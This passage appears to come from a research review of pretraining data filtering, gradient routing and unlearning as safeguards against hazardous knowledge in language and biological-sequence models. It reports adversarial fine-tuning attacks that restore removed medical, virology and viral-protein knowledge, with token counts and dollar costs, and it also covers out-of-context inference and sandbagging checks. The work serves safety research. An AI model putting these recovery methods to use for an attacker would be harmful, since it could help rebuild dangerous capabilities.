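No large collection of text has every medical word marked, so Rathi and Radford first needed a way to label the words. They started with Google's Gemma 2 9B and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each tend to respond to one topic or pattern. One language model described each feature, and another used the description to classify the feature as medical or not. About 600 features were classified as medical and passed a quality check.

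A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. The label then spread to any adjacent token that activated at least one of the features, even weakly, and this step repeated until no more tokens were added. The aim is to mark all of "insert the catheter", for example, and not just "catheter".

Running Gemma over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers used its labels to train a classifier that needed less. They pretrained two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so that the classifier could use the words on both sides of a token. A word like "virus" could refer to medicine or computer security, and often only the context shows which.

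There are two ways to use the classifier's marks on the corpus. In *loss masking*, the new model still reads the medical tokens as context but isn't trained to predict them. In *removal*, a blank placeholder also replaces each medical token, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps sentences intact, but the model may learn something about medical words from seeing them in context. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

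Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well they predicted medical articles. They expressed the results as a compute slowdown. If a filtered model trained with compute C_f reaches a certain loss (prediction error) on medical text, and an unfiltered model would need only compute C_b to reach the same loss, then

slowdown = C_f / C_b.

At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. An unfiltered model could therefore match the token-filtered one on medical text with less than 1/7,000 of the training compute.

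The 7,000-fold figure for token filtering is less reliable than the 30-fold figure for document filtering. The models followed a standard recipe in which training text grows in proportion to model size, so compute grows roughly with the square of model size. By that rule, the token-filtered model matches an unfiltered model of about 22 million parameters, and the document-filtered model matches one of about 330 million. The main series of models starts at 61 million, so the 7,000-fold figure appears to depend on extending the baseline's curve below its smallest model. Measuring by loss also favours token filtering, because the method directly changes how the model is trained to predict medical words, a point Rathi and Radford make about masking.

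For this reason they also tested the largest models on questions. All the filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, so the exams barely distinguished a 30-fold slowdown from a 7,000-fold one. The difference was clearer in written answers to common health questions, which token filtering made at least ten times less likely to be correct. Document filtering had a milder effect. When asked how adults get botulism, a kind of food poisoning, one token-filtered model gave bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.

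Token filtering also keeps useful text that document filtering discards. About half of the tokens in the documents that the document classifier flagged were not medical. At 521 million parameters, token filtering reduced the model's performance in biology less than document filtering did, for the same reduction in medicine.

Filtering still depends on good labels. Even the best classifier disagreed with the Gemma-based labels on 11% of tokens, and those labels also contain mistakes. When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's decisions, a small increase in error made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to flag more text, which raises recall, but the model also loses more harmless knowledge. Filtering that started 40% of the way through training was about ten times less effective than filtering from the beginning.

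Rathi and Radford also fine-tuned their models on medical articles until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered baseline. They compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on a chosen subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering took 1.5 times as many tokens to undo as RMU, loss masking took 3 times as many, and removal took 13 times as many. Removal therefore took about nine times as many tokens to undo as document filtering, a much smaller gap than the one between their pretraining slowdowns of 7,000 and 30 times. A large slowdown in pretraining does not mean that an attacker needs that much extra training to restore the capability.

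### Confining a subject to parameters that developers can delete

Developers can also train a model on the hazardous text and control where in the model the resulting knowledge is stored. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the general method. During training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a set of small adjustments to the model's parameters. Gradient routing restricts which parameters a given text can adjust.

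Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They set aside a small group of parameters for the hazardous subject and then treat the text according to its label:

- Text with a hazardous label adjusts only the reserved parameters.
- For text with a harmless label, they switch the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
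- Unlabelled text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero, which should delete the subject and leave the rest.

Shilov and colleagues first tried this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled, as if a classifier had missed it. To measure how much Spanish got into the rest of the model, they estimated how many Spanish tokens an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance. In one run, 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens had about the same effect on the remaining parameters as 965,000 tokens would have on an ordinary model, a leakage of less than 1%. With filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because a model learns from a missed document just as it learns from any other.

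The difference probably arises because the labelled Spanish makes the reserved parameters good at Spanish early on, and training on unlabelled Spanish stories then mostly adjusts the parameters that already handle Spanish. Gradient measurements partly support this. Spanish text moved the reserved parameters much more than English text did, but it moved the other parameters almost as much as English did. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of these adjustments matters as well as their size.

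Spanish is an easy case, since its vocabulary barely overlaps with English. In a harder test, the team tried to remove biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. They compared selective gradient masking with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. For the same performance on other subjects, masking left the model worse at biology than either filter did. The method needed about 5 or 6% more compute to reach the same general performance.

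Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found a similar advantage with a related method, which puts each sensitive subject in its own removable module. They trained models of 800 million parameters and hid half of the labels. The filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as the unfiltered baseline had 85% of the way through its training, compared with 60% for the modular model. A filter that misses half of its target therefore removes very little of the capability, and even the modular method leaves much of it.

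Shilov and colleagues don't expect their method to outperform a perfect filter with complete labels. Using their method would also change the argument for inability. The developer could no longer say that the model had never seen the material, and would have to show that everything the model learned from it was in the deleted part. A complete model would also exist before the deletion. Shilov and colleagues consider this useful because trusted researchers could have the full version, but the developer would have to keep that version from being stolen.

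### Does filtering get stronger or weaker as models grow?

Rathi and Radford found that the slowdown increased with model size for both document and token filtering. Roland and colleagues extended the range with seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They filtered out cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language, and kept virology. The larger the filtered model, the further it fell behind the baseline on the removed subjects, but it kept up on the rest. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, with only one run each at 2 and 5 billion parameters, and all of it comes from prediction loss.

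Roland and colleagues suggest an explanation. A small model improves on nuclear physics papers mainly by learning ordinary English, which it can learn from any text. A large model has already learned the English, so more of its further improvement comes from learning physics, which the filtered model was not trained on.

This explanation also shows why the trend is weaker support for an inability argument than it seems. The gap can widen because the unfiltered model is learning faster, while the filtered model goes on improving. Suppose the two losses follow

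unfiltered loss = a × C^(−α) and filtered loss = b × C^(−β),

where C is training compute and β is smaller than α, as Rathi and Radford's results imply for medical text. Setting the losses equal shows that the unfiltered compute needed to match the filtered model grows as C^(β/α), and the slowdown grows as C^(1−β/α). If β were half of α, then 100 times more compute would make the slowdown ten times larger. It would also make the filtered model equivalent to an unfiltered model with ten times more compute than before. A developer could correctly report that filtering had become more effective while the filtered model knew more about the subject. Part of that improvement would be better general English, and loss alone doesn't show how much.

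Fine-tuning results are less encouraging about the effect of model size. Glarou and Jaggi measured how many tokens of PubMed, a collection of medical articles, each filtered model needed to match the unfiltered baseline's loss on similar articles. They also tested their own method, which combines document filtering with suppression. After every fifty normal training steps, one step makes the model worse at predicting strongly medical text. The table gives their results in millions of tokens.

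| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Document filtering was no harder to undo in the largest model than in the smallest, although the largest was nine times the size and trained on about nine times as much text. Token filtering became slightly harder to undo, but the researchers also filtered more of the text for the largest model. Only suppression became substantially harder to undo with scale, and reversing it still took just 0.01% as many tokens as pretraining.

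These numbers are so small that they probably don't measure medical knowledge alone. A hundred thousand tokens is a small stack of journal articles, too little to teach a model medicine. The baseline had trained on educational web pages, so both models were new to the style of PubMed, and some of the fine-tuning presumably taught the filtered model how medical papers are written. When Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia for the baseline, the fine-tuning text and the test, their weakly filtered model needed 85 million tokens of biology to catch up, about 60% of all the biology in the original corpus. The choice of test text can apparently change the measured amount of fine-tuning text needed by a factor of hundreds, so Glarou and Jaggi's figures are better for comparing methods than for estimating what an attacker would need.

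The main objection to relying on scale is that larger models can learn more from fewer examples. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the trend could be U-shaped, with filtering becoming more effective up to some model size and then less effective, as models become able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses. Gu and colleagues' falling threshold is a specific reason to expect this. Shilov and colleagues cite another from research on data poisoning, where an attacker plants text to change a model's behaviour. The number of planted documents needed stays roughly constant as models and their corpora grow. If missed hazardous documents work the same way, a filter with a fixed recall would let through more of them as the corpus grew, and eventually enough to teach the skill. The comparison may not hold, though, because a poisoning attack usually teaches one simple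 response, while making a weapon requires many connected facts.

Labelling data is also harder when the model being trained is larger. Rathi and Radford's labels came from models far more capable than the ones they were training, but a developer at the frontier has no such model to use. Rathi and Radford found that a token classifier could improve on labels from a much weaker model, while a document classifier could not. This makes token filtering more promising for the largest models, although they tested the classifiers only on medical text.

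The measured trend doesn't rule out the objection. If the leftover facts were below the learning threshold in every model tested, filtering would look better at each size until a model was large enough to learn them. Gu and colleagues warn that small models may give little indication of what larger ones will learn from a small share of the data. The largest model in any of these scaling series has 5 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, but only at that size, so their results can't show a trend. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) describes experiments on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but those models had already gone through ordinary pretraining before they were modified.

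Scaling may well continue to widen the gap between filtered and unfiltered models, but a much larger filtered model could still know hazardous facts. Whether it does depends on how much the filter missed and how little exposure the model needs to learn them. A developer could test this directly with Gu and colleagues' method, by planting invented, harmless facts in the corpus about as often as it believes real hazardous facts get past its filter. If the finished model can recite the invented facts, the developer should assume that the model has learned some of the real ones too.

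## How much retraining restores the missing knowledge

When a model fails a biology test, an evaluator can train it further on biology papers and watch how quickly its score rises. If the model has the knowledge but suppresses it, a little training should be enough to undo the suppression. If the model never learned the subject, it should need more training because it has to learn the subject from the papers. Researchers test this through adversarial fine-tuning, in which they play the attacker by training a filtered model on text from the removed subject. They measure how much data and computation the model needs to match its unfiltered baseline.

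An evaluator can use the amount of retraining a model needs to look for hidden knowledge or to estimate the resources an attacker would need. These uses require different comparisons. For hidden knowledge, the ideal comparison is with a similar model that never had the knowledge and is trained on the same data. Suppose this untaught model needs 100 million tokens to reach a certain score. A model that reaches it in 1 million probably already had most of the knowledge, while one that needs about 100 million probably lacked it, as it seemed to. If a model needs a billion, something other than missing knowledge is obstructing its learning. For an attacker, the untaught model is irrelevant. The relevant comparison is with the attacker's money, skill and data, which may easily be enough to retrain a model on 100 million tokens.

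Every filter misses something, so nobody has a text model trained on none of the dangerous material. A filtered model is the closest substitute, and it makes a good control for unlearning methods. But without a cleaner model to compare it with, it would be hard to tell whether the missed documents help it learn the material slightly faster during retraining.

### Ten thousand steps on biology papers

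To attack their models, O'Brien and colleagues retrained them on the 24,453 papers that WMDP's developers had labelled as proxy material. They went through the papers twice, for a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (parameter updates). The earlier attacks in their comparison had used at most 3,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice by adjusting all of its parameters and twice by training a small set of added ones. The papers included those that WMDP's developers had used to write the test questions, which also favored the attacker.

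For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues attacked unfiltered models that they had treated with circuit breaking, the post-training method that scrambles internal activity on the target subject. They also treated some of these models with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity to provoke the unwanted behaviour and then trains the model to resist. They report that the filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected by existing post-training methods.

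It is less clear how close the filtered models came to the unfiltered baseline by the end of retraining. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores during retraining as curves without listing the final values. They call the models resistant for up to 10,000 steps, while *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) cites the same experiment as showing that it takes up to 10,000 steps to recover the lost performance. The two descriptions are compatible if the scores rose slowly and came close to the baseline only at the end. But a safety case must establish whether any gap remained, so a developer who relies on this experiment should report the final scores next to the baseline's original ones.

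The clearest evidence about hidden knowledge comes from a milder test, in which the team repeated the fine-tuning with Wikipedia articles (the WikiText dataset) instead of the biology papers. General articles should teach a model little or nothing about the proxy questions, so a rise in its score would mean that it already had the knowledge. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology scores, but the filtered models' scores did not change.

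This is good evidence that the filtered models had no hidden body of knowledge that ordinary training could bring out. It doesn't show that they had no knowledge of the subject, because they could have learned facts from documents that the filter missed. Those facts would already have counted towards the scores before retraining, and training on unrelated text would not have changed that.

The unrelated-text test also matters because companies routinely fine-tune open-weight models on their own documents. If fine-tuning on unrelated text removes a safeguard, these companies could disable it without meaning to.

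Only the attack on the models' internal activity worked, and it raised multiple-choice scores but not cloze scores. The researchers searched for changes to that activity that made the filtered models answer 32 practice questions correctly, then applied the same changes during the test. Thirty-two answers cannot contain much virology, so the improvement must have come largely from something the models already had, either leftover knowledge or skill at spotting the right option.

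O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack made the models better at guessing. If it raised scores just as much when the models saw only the answer options, that would confirm it. Combining filtering with circuit breaking made the models more resistant to this attack, but a developer who added circuit breaking would again be relying partly on suppression.

### Cheap computing and expensive data

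The models were pretrained on 550 billion tokens, so an attack of 305 million tokens uses about 0.06% as much data. A full training run took about 15,600 GPU-hours, and 0.06% of that is roughly nine hours on one GPU. Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar figure from the reported running times and estimate that one attack costs about $50, if the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model.

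O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is not much training in absolute terms. Anyone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more at little extra cost. The researchers think good data may be the greater obstacle. WMDP cost over $200,000 to make, and they estimate that a high-quality fine-tuning set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert work. Truly hazardous material should be even harder to collect than harmless proxies.

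The argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 is a poor estimate of what an attacker would pay. It covered expert-written exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need, as well as the papers, which came from PubMed, where anyone can search. However, the most dangerous knowledge may not be in any public paper. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a dataset relates to how well it works. They did not release the documents their filter removed, which an attacker could have used to save some of that effort.

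The public account of the work was much more confident. The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* quotes a co-author, Stephen Casper of the UK AI Security Institute, as saying that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment doesn't support the headline, because it tested answers to proxy questions and not whether a model could perform a dangerous task. The quotation is also unsupported, since a model that can learn from text has a basis for acquiring whatever the text teaches. Under the attacks the team tried, the filtered models did learn, but slowly enough to do better than the alternatives.

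### Making a subject harder to learn

If a filtered model can be taught the missing knowledge as easily as any other model new to the subject, a developer might try to make that teaching harder. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with false biology papers, which slightly delayed relearning at most. Glarou and Jaggi had better results with DETER, which combines document filtering with suppression.

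In a test that used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject, a model with 1.03 billion parameters needed 2.09 million tokens of retraining to relearn the subject after suppression, about twenty times as many as after filtering alone. The general side effects were small, although the suppressed model was somewhat worse than the filtered one at biology, the subject closest to medicine.

These experiments also show that scores before retraining are a poor guide to how much retraining a model needs to recover the missing knowledge. Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU, an unlearning method, to the filtered model after pretraining. The RMU model seemed to know less than the suppressed model because it assigned lower probabilities to the right answers to medical questions. Yet it needed only 0.15 million tokens of retraining to match the baseline, about a fourteenth as many as the suppressed model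 needed.

Training algorithms keep running averages of recent updates, and the researchers normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When the two shared averages in a model of 113 million parameters, the prediction error on medical text rose to 10.99 above the unfiltered baseline, compared with 0.47 with separate averages. But the amount of retraining needed to restore the knowledge was nearly the same, at 1.62 and 1.66 times that needed after filtering alone. Nearly all of the extra error disappeared in the first few steps of fine-tuning.

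But slow relearning doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge either. The suppressed model took twenty times as long to retrain as a model trained without the medical documents, so something was obstructing the retraining. Glarou and Jaggi leave open whether suppressed models contain less medical knowledge or organise what they have differently. For a safety case, an obstruction might be just as useful as missing knowledge, but it requires different evidence. The developer would have to show that an attacker cannot get around it, which is much the same problem that post-training safeguards have.

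The twentyfold figure also refers to error on medical articles, and the results on medical questions were less favourable. Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack on their largest models until it had used about 16 million tokens, or 0.08% of the number used in pretraining. At that point, the suppressed model still did worse on the questions than the document-filtered model, but it matched a model trained on token-filtered data.

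The absolute amount of retraining needed is still tiny. Training on 2.09 million tokens takes about a minute on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI training, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. Every model that Glarou and Jaggi attacked reached the baseline's error within the budget they allowed.

### Viruses left out of biological models

Filtering is also the usual safeguard for models that read biological sequences. *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) describes Evo 2, a model trained on 9 trillion DNA base pairs to predict the next letter of a genome. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. Their stated aim was to avoid spreading "the capability to manipulate and design pathogenic human viruses". *The time window before biological AI spreads*,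 a commentary on the governance of such models, points out that the exclusion weakened the model's predictions about human viruses.

Two groups then tried to reverse the exclusion. Black, Hanke and colleagues (*Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, 2025) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect humans and tested it on 12 others. As a control, they fine-tuned a second copy on viruses that infect bacteria, a kind already included in Evo 2's pretraining data.

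The test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between. DNA has four letters, so a model that guesses at random has a perplexity of 4. On the 12 unseen viruses, the median was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model trained on human viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The model trained on human viruses scored 2.16 on its 110 training genomes, so most of what it learned was about those particular viruses.

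Black and colleagues also tested whether the models could identify mutations that help the virus that causes Covid escape antibodies, after keeping that virus out of the fine-tuning data. They scored each model by how likely it was to rank a random escape mutation above a random harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and neither the original model nor the control did better. The fine-tuned model scored 0.59, and EVEscape, a tool built for the task, scored 0.8.

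The paper concludes that fine-tuning might circumvent data exclusion "to some degree", which seems fair. Performance partly recovered on a small set of viruses, but the team had to shorten the stretch of DNA that the model could read at once, which may have limited the recovery. There was also no unfiltered Evo 2 to compare with, so, as Maiwald and colleagues note, nobody can tell how much performance the exclusion had removed.

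Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that recovery depended on how closely the new data was related to the target. They fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on most species of a genus, and in less than one GPU-hour it learned to predict a held-out species from that genus about as well as it predicted the harmless DNA from its pretraining. When they tested it on a different genus of the same family, perplexity fell by about 20% after 1,000 steps in one experiment and did not improve significantly after 2,000 steps in another.

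Wei and colleagues also calculated the rank correlation between the model's predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Fine-tuning for 28.9 GPU-hours raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164. That is still weak, but it is close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose developers had not filtered out these viruses.

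A simple statistical model trained to make predictions from Evo 2's internal activity got comparable results without fine-tuning Evo 2. Some of the knowledge came from the several thousand laboratory measurements used to train the statistical model. But Evo 2 still had internal representations that were useful for studying the excluded viruses, which a test of its ordinary output would not have revealed.

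Neither Evo 2 study had an unfiltered model for comparison, but Maiwald and colleagues made this comparison for proteins. They pretrained models with ESM-2's design, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. A protein database records which organism each sequence comes from, so the team could remove viral proteins far more completely than is possible when filtering web text. In the strictest version, they also removed non-viral proteins closely related to viral ones.

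The filter worked, especially in larger models. At 3 billion parameters, it lowered the average correlation between the model's predictions and laboratory measurements by 0.124 on viral proteins and left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. When the team then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences, all of them matched their unfiltered counterparts. The table gives the cost of this fine-tuning at the rate Maiwald and colleagues use, $4 per hour on an H100.

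| Model size (parameters) | Cost to restore prediction of viral proteins | Cost to restore prediction of mutation effects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 35 million | under $0.15 | under $0.50 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 | under $0.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 | $2 to $4 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 | $16 to $23 |

Larger models learned more from each training step, but they had a larger gap to close because their unfiltered counterparts performed so much better. The cost of retraining therefore rose with model size, roughly in proportion between the two largest models. If that continued, restoring a model a hundred times larger than the biggest one would cost between $5,000 and $8,000. Some targets were cheaper to restore than the averages suggest. At 650 million parameters, restoring performance on the viruses of greatest concern cost about a third of the amount in the table.

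The restored models seem to have regained the real ability. When Maiwald and colleagues further trained a restored model and a model built on unfiltered data, using laboratory measurements for both, the two performed almost equally well.

Fine-tuning only on permitted data, in this case measurements of non-viral proteins, also raised the filtered model's average correlation on viral proteins, from 0.141 to 0.214. This closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. The same training improved the unfiltered model too, so a gap remained between them. But a safety case sets a limit on what the model itself can do, and the filtered model became more capable without seeing any viral sequences in training. WikiText had no such effect on O'Brien and colleagues' language models, probably because encyclopedia text has much less in common with virology than non-viral proteins have with viral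 ones.

Biological sequences are in some ways the worst case for filtering because the missing data is already sorted and labelled in public databases. In the same studies, though, training on one family of viruses did little to improve a model's performance on distant families, so restricting access to a few sensitive datasets might protect more than filtering can on its own. None of these tests measured the ability to cause harm, and predictions that correlate with laboratory data are far from enough to make a weapon.

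### What a finite cost supports

The developer of an open-weight model can use these measurements to support a claim about how much retraining an attacker needs, for instance that the least demanding known attack requires a certain number of tokens from a dataset that is hard to obtain. This is weaker than a claim of inability, which has to hold even against someone who does that retraining. An experiment also gives only an upper limit on the retraining needed, because an attacker may find a more efficient method. And once one person has restored a model and uploaded it, everyone else can download the restored version for free.

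The skill needed for retraining may not remain an obstacle for long. The Effective Altruism Forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that AI agents are taking over the engineering work of fine-tuning, so cost will be almost the only barrier left. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, treats filtering in open-weight biological models as a way to slow or deter attackers without blocking them. A developer could still make a respectable case for filtering on that basis, but it would have to specify which attackers it means and estimate what they can afford.

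For a closed model, the amount of retraining needed to restore the missing knowledge matters less, because outsiders cannot retrain the model unless the company lets them. It is more useful for diagnosing whether the knowledge is absent or only hidden. If a model's biology score stays the same through unrelated training, and rises on biology papers no faster than the score of a model that never learned the material, then a jailbreak probably has no hidden knowledge to release and the model was probably not sandbagging. O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that resistance to many kinds of tampering is evidence that a model lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. They see this as progress towards inability arguments for closed models.

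Each time the company updates the model, the new training may reintroduce the filtered subject and invalidate that evidence, so the company would have to filter the new data and repeat the tests. It would also have to keep the parameters secure, because a thief who copied them could retrain the model as easily as anyone can retrain an open one.

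## Inferring a withheld fact from hints scattered through the training data

A retraining attack gives the model new text on the missing subject. That text might be unnecessary if the documents left after filtering already imply the removed facts. Thousands of harmless documents can each reveal a little about a fact that none of them states, and a filter that checks each document separately would likely keep them all.

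Researchers call the ability to use such documents out-of-context reasoning. The model draws a conclusion from facts in its training data, none of which is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues introduced the term in 2023, after fine-tuning language models on descriptions of made-up chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. When they prompted a model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, as Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) recount in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*.

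A filter could have prevented this by removing the description. The harder case for filtering is a fact that no document states.

### The unnamed city

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could recover a hazardous fact after a developer had deleted every statement of it. They suggested that descriptions of standard laboratory protocols might still provide indirect evidence. Their experiments used harmless facts. They fine-tuned models on documents that each depended on a hidden fact without revealing it, then asked questions in a different form, which a model could answer reliably only if it had inferred the fact. The prompts contained none of the training documents, and the model had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

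In the main example, the hidden fact was the identity of a city. The researchers gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to state the distance and direction from each code-named city to various known cities. The known cities were all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so the model could not learn the location from a nearby city. The researchers also added a random error of up to 200 kilometres to every distance. Each hidden city had 5,045 training examples, most of which compared it with 500 known cities in several phrasings.

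One distance places a city somewhere on a circle around the known city. A second distance narrows this to the two points where the circles cross, and a third is normally enough to tell which point is correct. The added errors make the circles less precise, but they average out over hundreds of distances. A person could solve the puzzle with a globe. GPT-3.5 had to do something equivalent during training, from examples that never required it to name a city.

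When asked which city a code name stood for, the fine-tuned models gave the right name 56% of the time. A model that had learned the five names but not which was which would average 20%. The models could also use the answer. When asked to pick a common food in the hidden city from five options, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they put 57% of their probability on the right one. This requires connecting the code name to a country and the country to its cooking.

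Two features of the design made the task easier. Every prompt, in training and in testing, began by saying that the model worked for a GPS company that assigns ID numbers to real cities, which narrowed the range of possible answers. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models identified it as Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby places in Turkey. They could tell Paris from London but had trouble telling Paris from a small French town. The 56% therefore applies to answers that the model was already likely to give.

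### Coins, functions and hidden bits

Treutlein and colleagues ran four other tasks, which rely less on geography.

| Task | Content of each training example | What the model had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | The result of one flip of a named coin | Which way the coin is biased, and how strongly |
| Functions | One input and output of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition |
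| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs of one of two functions, with no name given | Which two functions are in use |
| Parity | Whether the sum of several hidden bits is odd or even | Whether each bit is 0 or 1 |

The coin task shows that models can combine evidence from a large number of documents. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time, with 90% accuracy, takes at least 122 flips. When asked to choose between the two figures, every model preferred 80%, but models trained on an 80% coin preferred it more strongly. The researchers could use the strength of this preference to correctly identify which coin a model was trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models did less well at stating the bias directly, and they exaggerated it, giving heads a probability above 90% for a coin that landed heads 80%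 of the time.

In the functions task, GPT-3.5 was trained on 19 simple functions and could then correctly define most of the simplest ones in the programming language Python. It could also work backwards from an output to an input, which it had not been trained to do. But the results were erratic. The model defined "subtract 1" correctly about 65% of the time but showed no sign that it had identified "add 5", often answering "add 2" or "add 3" instead. It struggled with functions that combine two operations, such as multiplying by 3 and then adding 2.

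In the parity task, GPT-3.5 assigned about 80% probability to the correct value of each hidden bit, compared with 50% for guessing. Results were weakest on the mixture task, even though the models predicted the outputs almost perfectly. They did poorly at picking the two functions from a list of five, but better than the baseline.

Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the training examples into the prompt of a model that had not trained on them. GPT-3.5 then failed on the cities, the coins and the parity task, and did worse than the fine-tuned models on the other two. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when asked. The comparison favored fine-tuning, which used thousands of examples, and the researchers made no effort to improve the prompts. Still, pasting hints into a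 prompt is a natural way to test whether a model can piece them together, and for these tasks it would have given false reassurance.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both. On three of the four it was no better at the training task, so its advantage seems to come from drawing the conclusion. But the two models may differ in design and in how OpenAI fine-tunes them, and a comparison within one model family gave a less clear result. On the parity task, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 did better than the 70-billion version when the researchers asked for the bits directly, but worse on some of the indirect questions.

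### A label for something the model already knows

GPT-3.5 had already learned a great deal about Paris before the experiment, so it only had to learn that "City 50337" was another name for the city. If developers remove a whole subject from a model's training data, the model may have no comparable concept to connect the hints to.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that this matters. They repeated the city and function tasks on Google's Gemma 3 12B, along with a task in which a model trains on risky choices and then has to describe itself as risky. They fine-tuned with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Then they measured how the added parameters changed the model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each point in the text. They compared the change on 20 tokens from a training example with the change on 20 tokens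 from an unrelated passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In nearly every case, the changes pointed along the same line. Fine-tuning had in effect taught the model to add one fixed list of numbers, known as a steering vector, whatever the text was about.

Wang and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly instead of fine-tuning the model. For the city and function tasks, they added the vector only where the code name appeared. This worked at least as well as LoRA. The result led them to what they call a "fuzzy hypothesis" that the model already represents the hidden concept and uses it in many ways, and that training finds a vector that pushes the model towards it. That would explain why a model trained only on distances can answer a question about food.

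If the hypothesis is right, the vector cannot push a model towards the withheld subject if the model has no concept of it. One reason for caution is that Gemma did much worse on the city task than GPT-3.5 had. Also, when Wang and colleagues trained added parameters in every layer, the model learned the distances and function outputs but could hardly answer the other questions, so most of the analysis concerns versions with added parameters in a single layer. Changes that small can redirect what a model knows but have little room to build a new concept, so the method may have favoured the result. The learned vectors also looked very different from the obvious candidate, the difference between the model's activity on "London" and on the code name for London.

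More importantly, the hypothesis concerns fine-tuning, but a filter acts before pretraining. A model first forms its concepts during pretraining, often from text that uses a word thousands of times without defining it. Rathi and Radford cite out-of-context reasoning for this reason when they caution that loss masking may still let a model learn something about the medical words it reads.

Most later examples of out-of-context reasoning, like the city task, rely on familiar concepts. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) lists several. A model fine-tuned on insecure code could state that its code is insecure, and a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to behave more generally as if it lived in the nineteenth century. Both models presumably already knew about insecure code and the nineteenth century.

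In the function and parity tasks, the model comes closer to building something new. It could not have learned in pretraining that a particular string of letters meant "add 883", yet GPT-3.5 identified that function in an extra test with large constants. The value of a hidden bit is equally arbitrary. In both tasks, however, the model only had to infer a familiar item, such as a number or a standard operation. When Treutlein and colleagues asked the model to apply one inferred function to the output of another, it beat the baseline by only 6 percentage points, even after practice on the same kind of question with other functions.

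Whether a model could infer what a filter removed depends largely on the kind of knowledge that is missing. If the filter removed only the statement of which familiar option works, the options are all still in the model, and the city experiment suggests that it might infer the right one. If the missing knowledge is a procedure with many connected steps, or a concept that appears nowhere else in the corpus, none of these tasks shows that a model could rebuild it. Broad filters have an advantage here. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list must have removed many hints and much of the vocabulary along with the explicit statements.

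### Thousands of hints about the same thing

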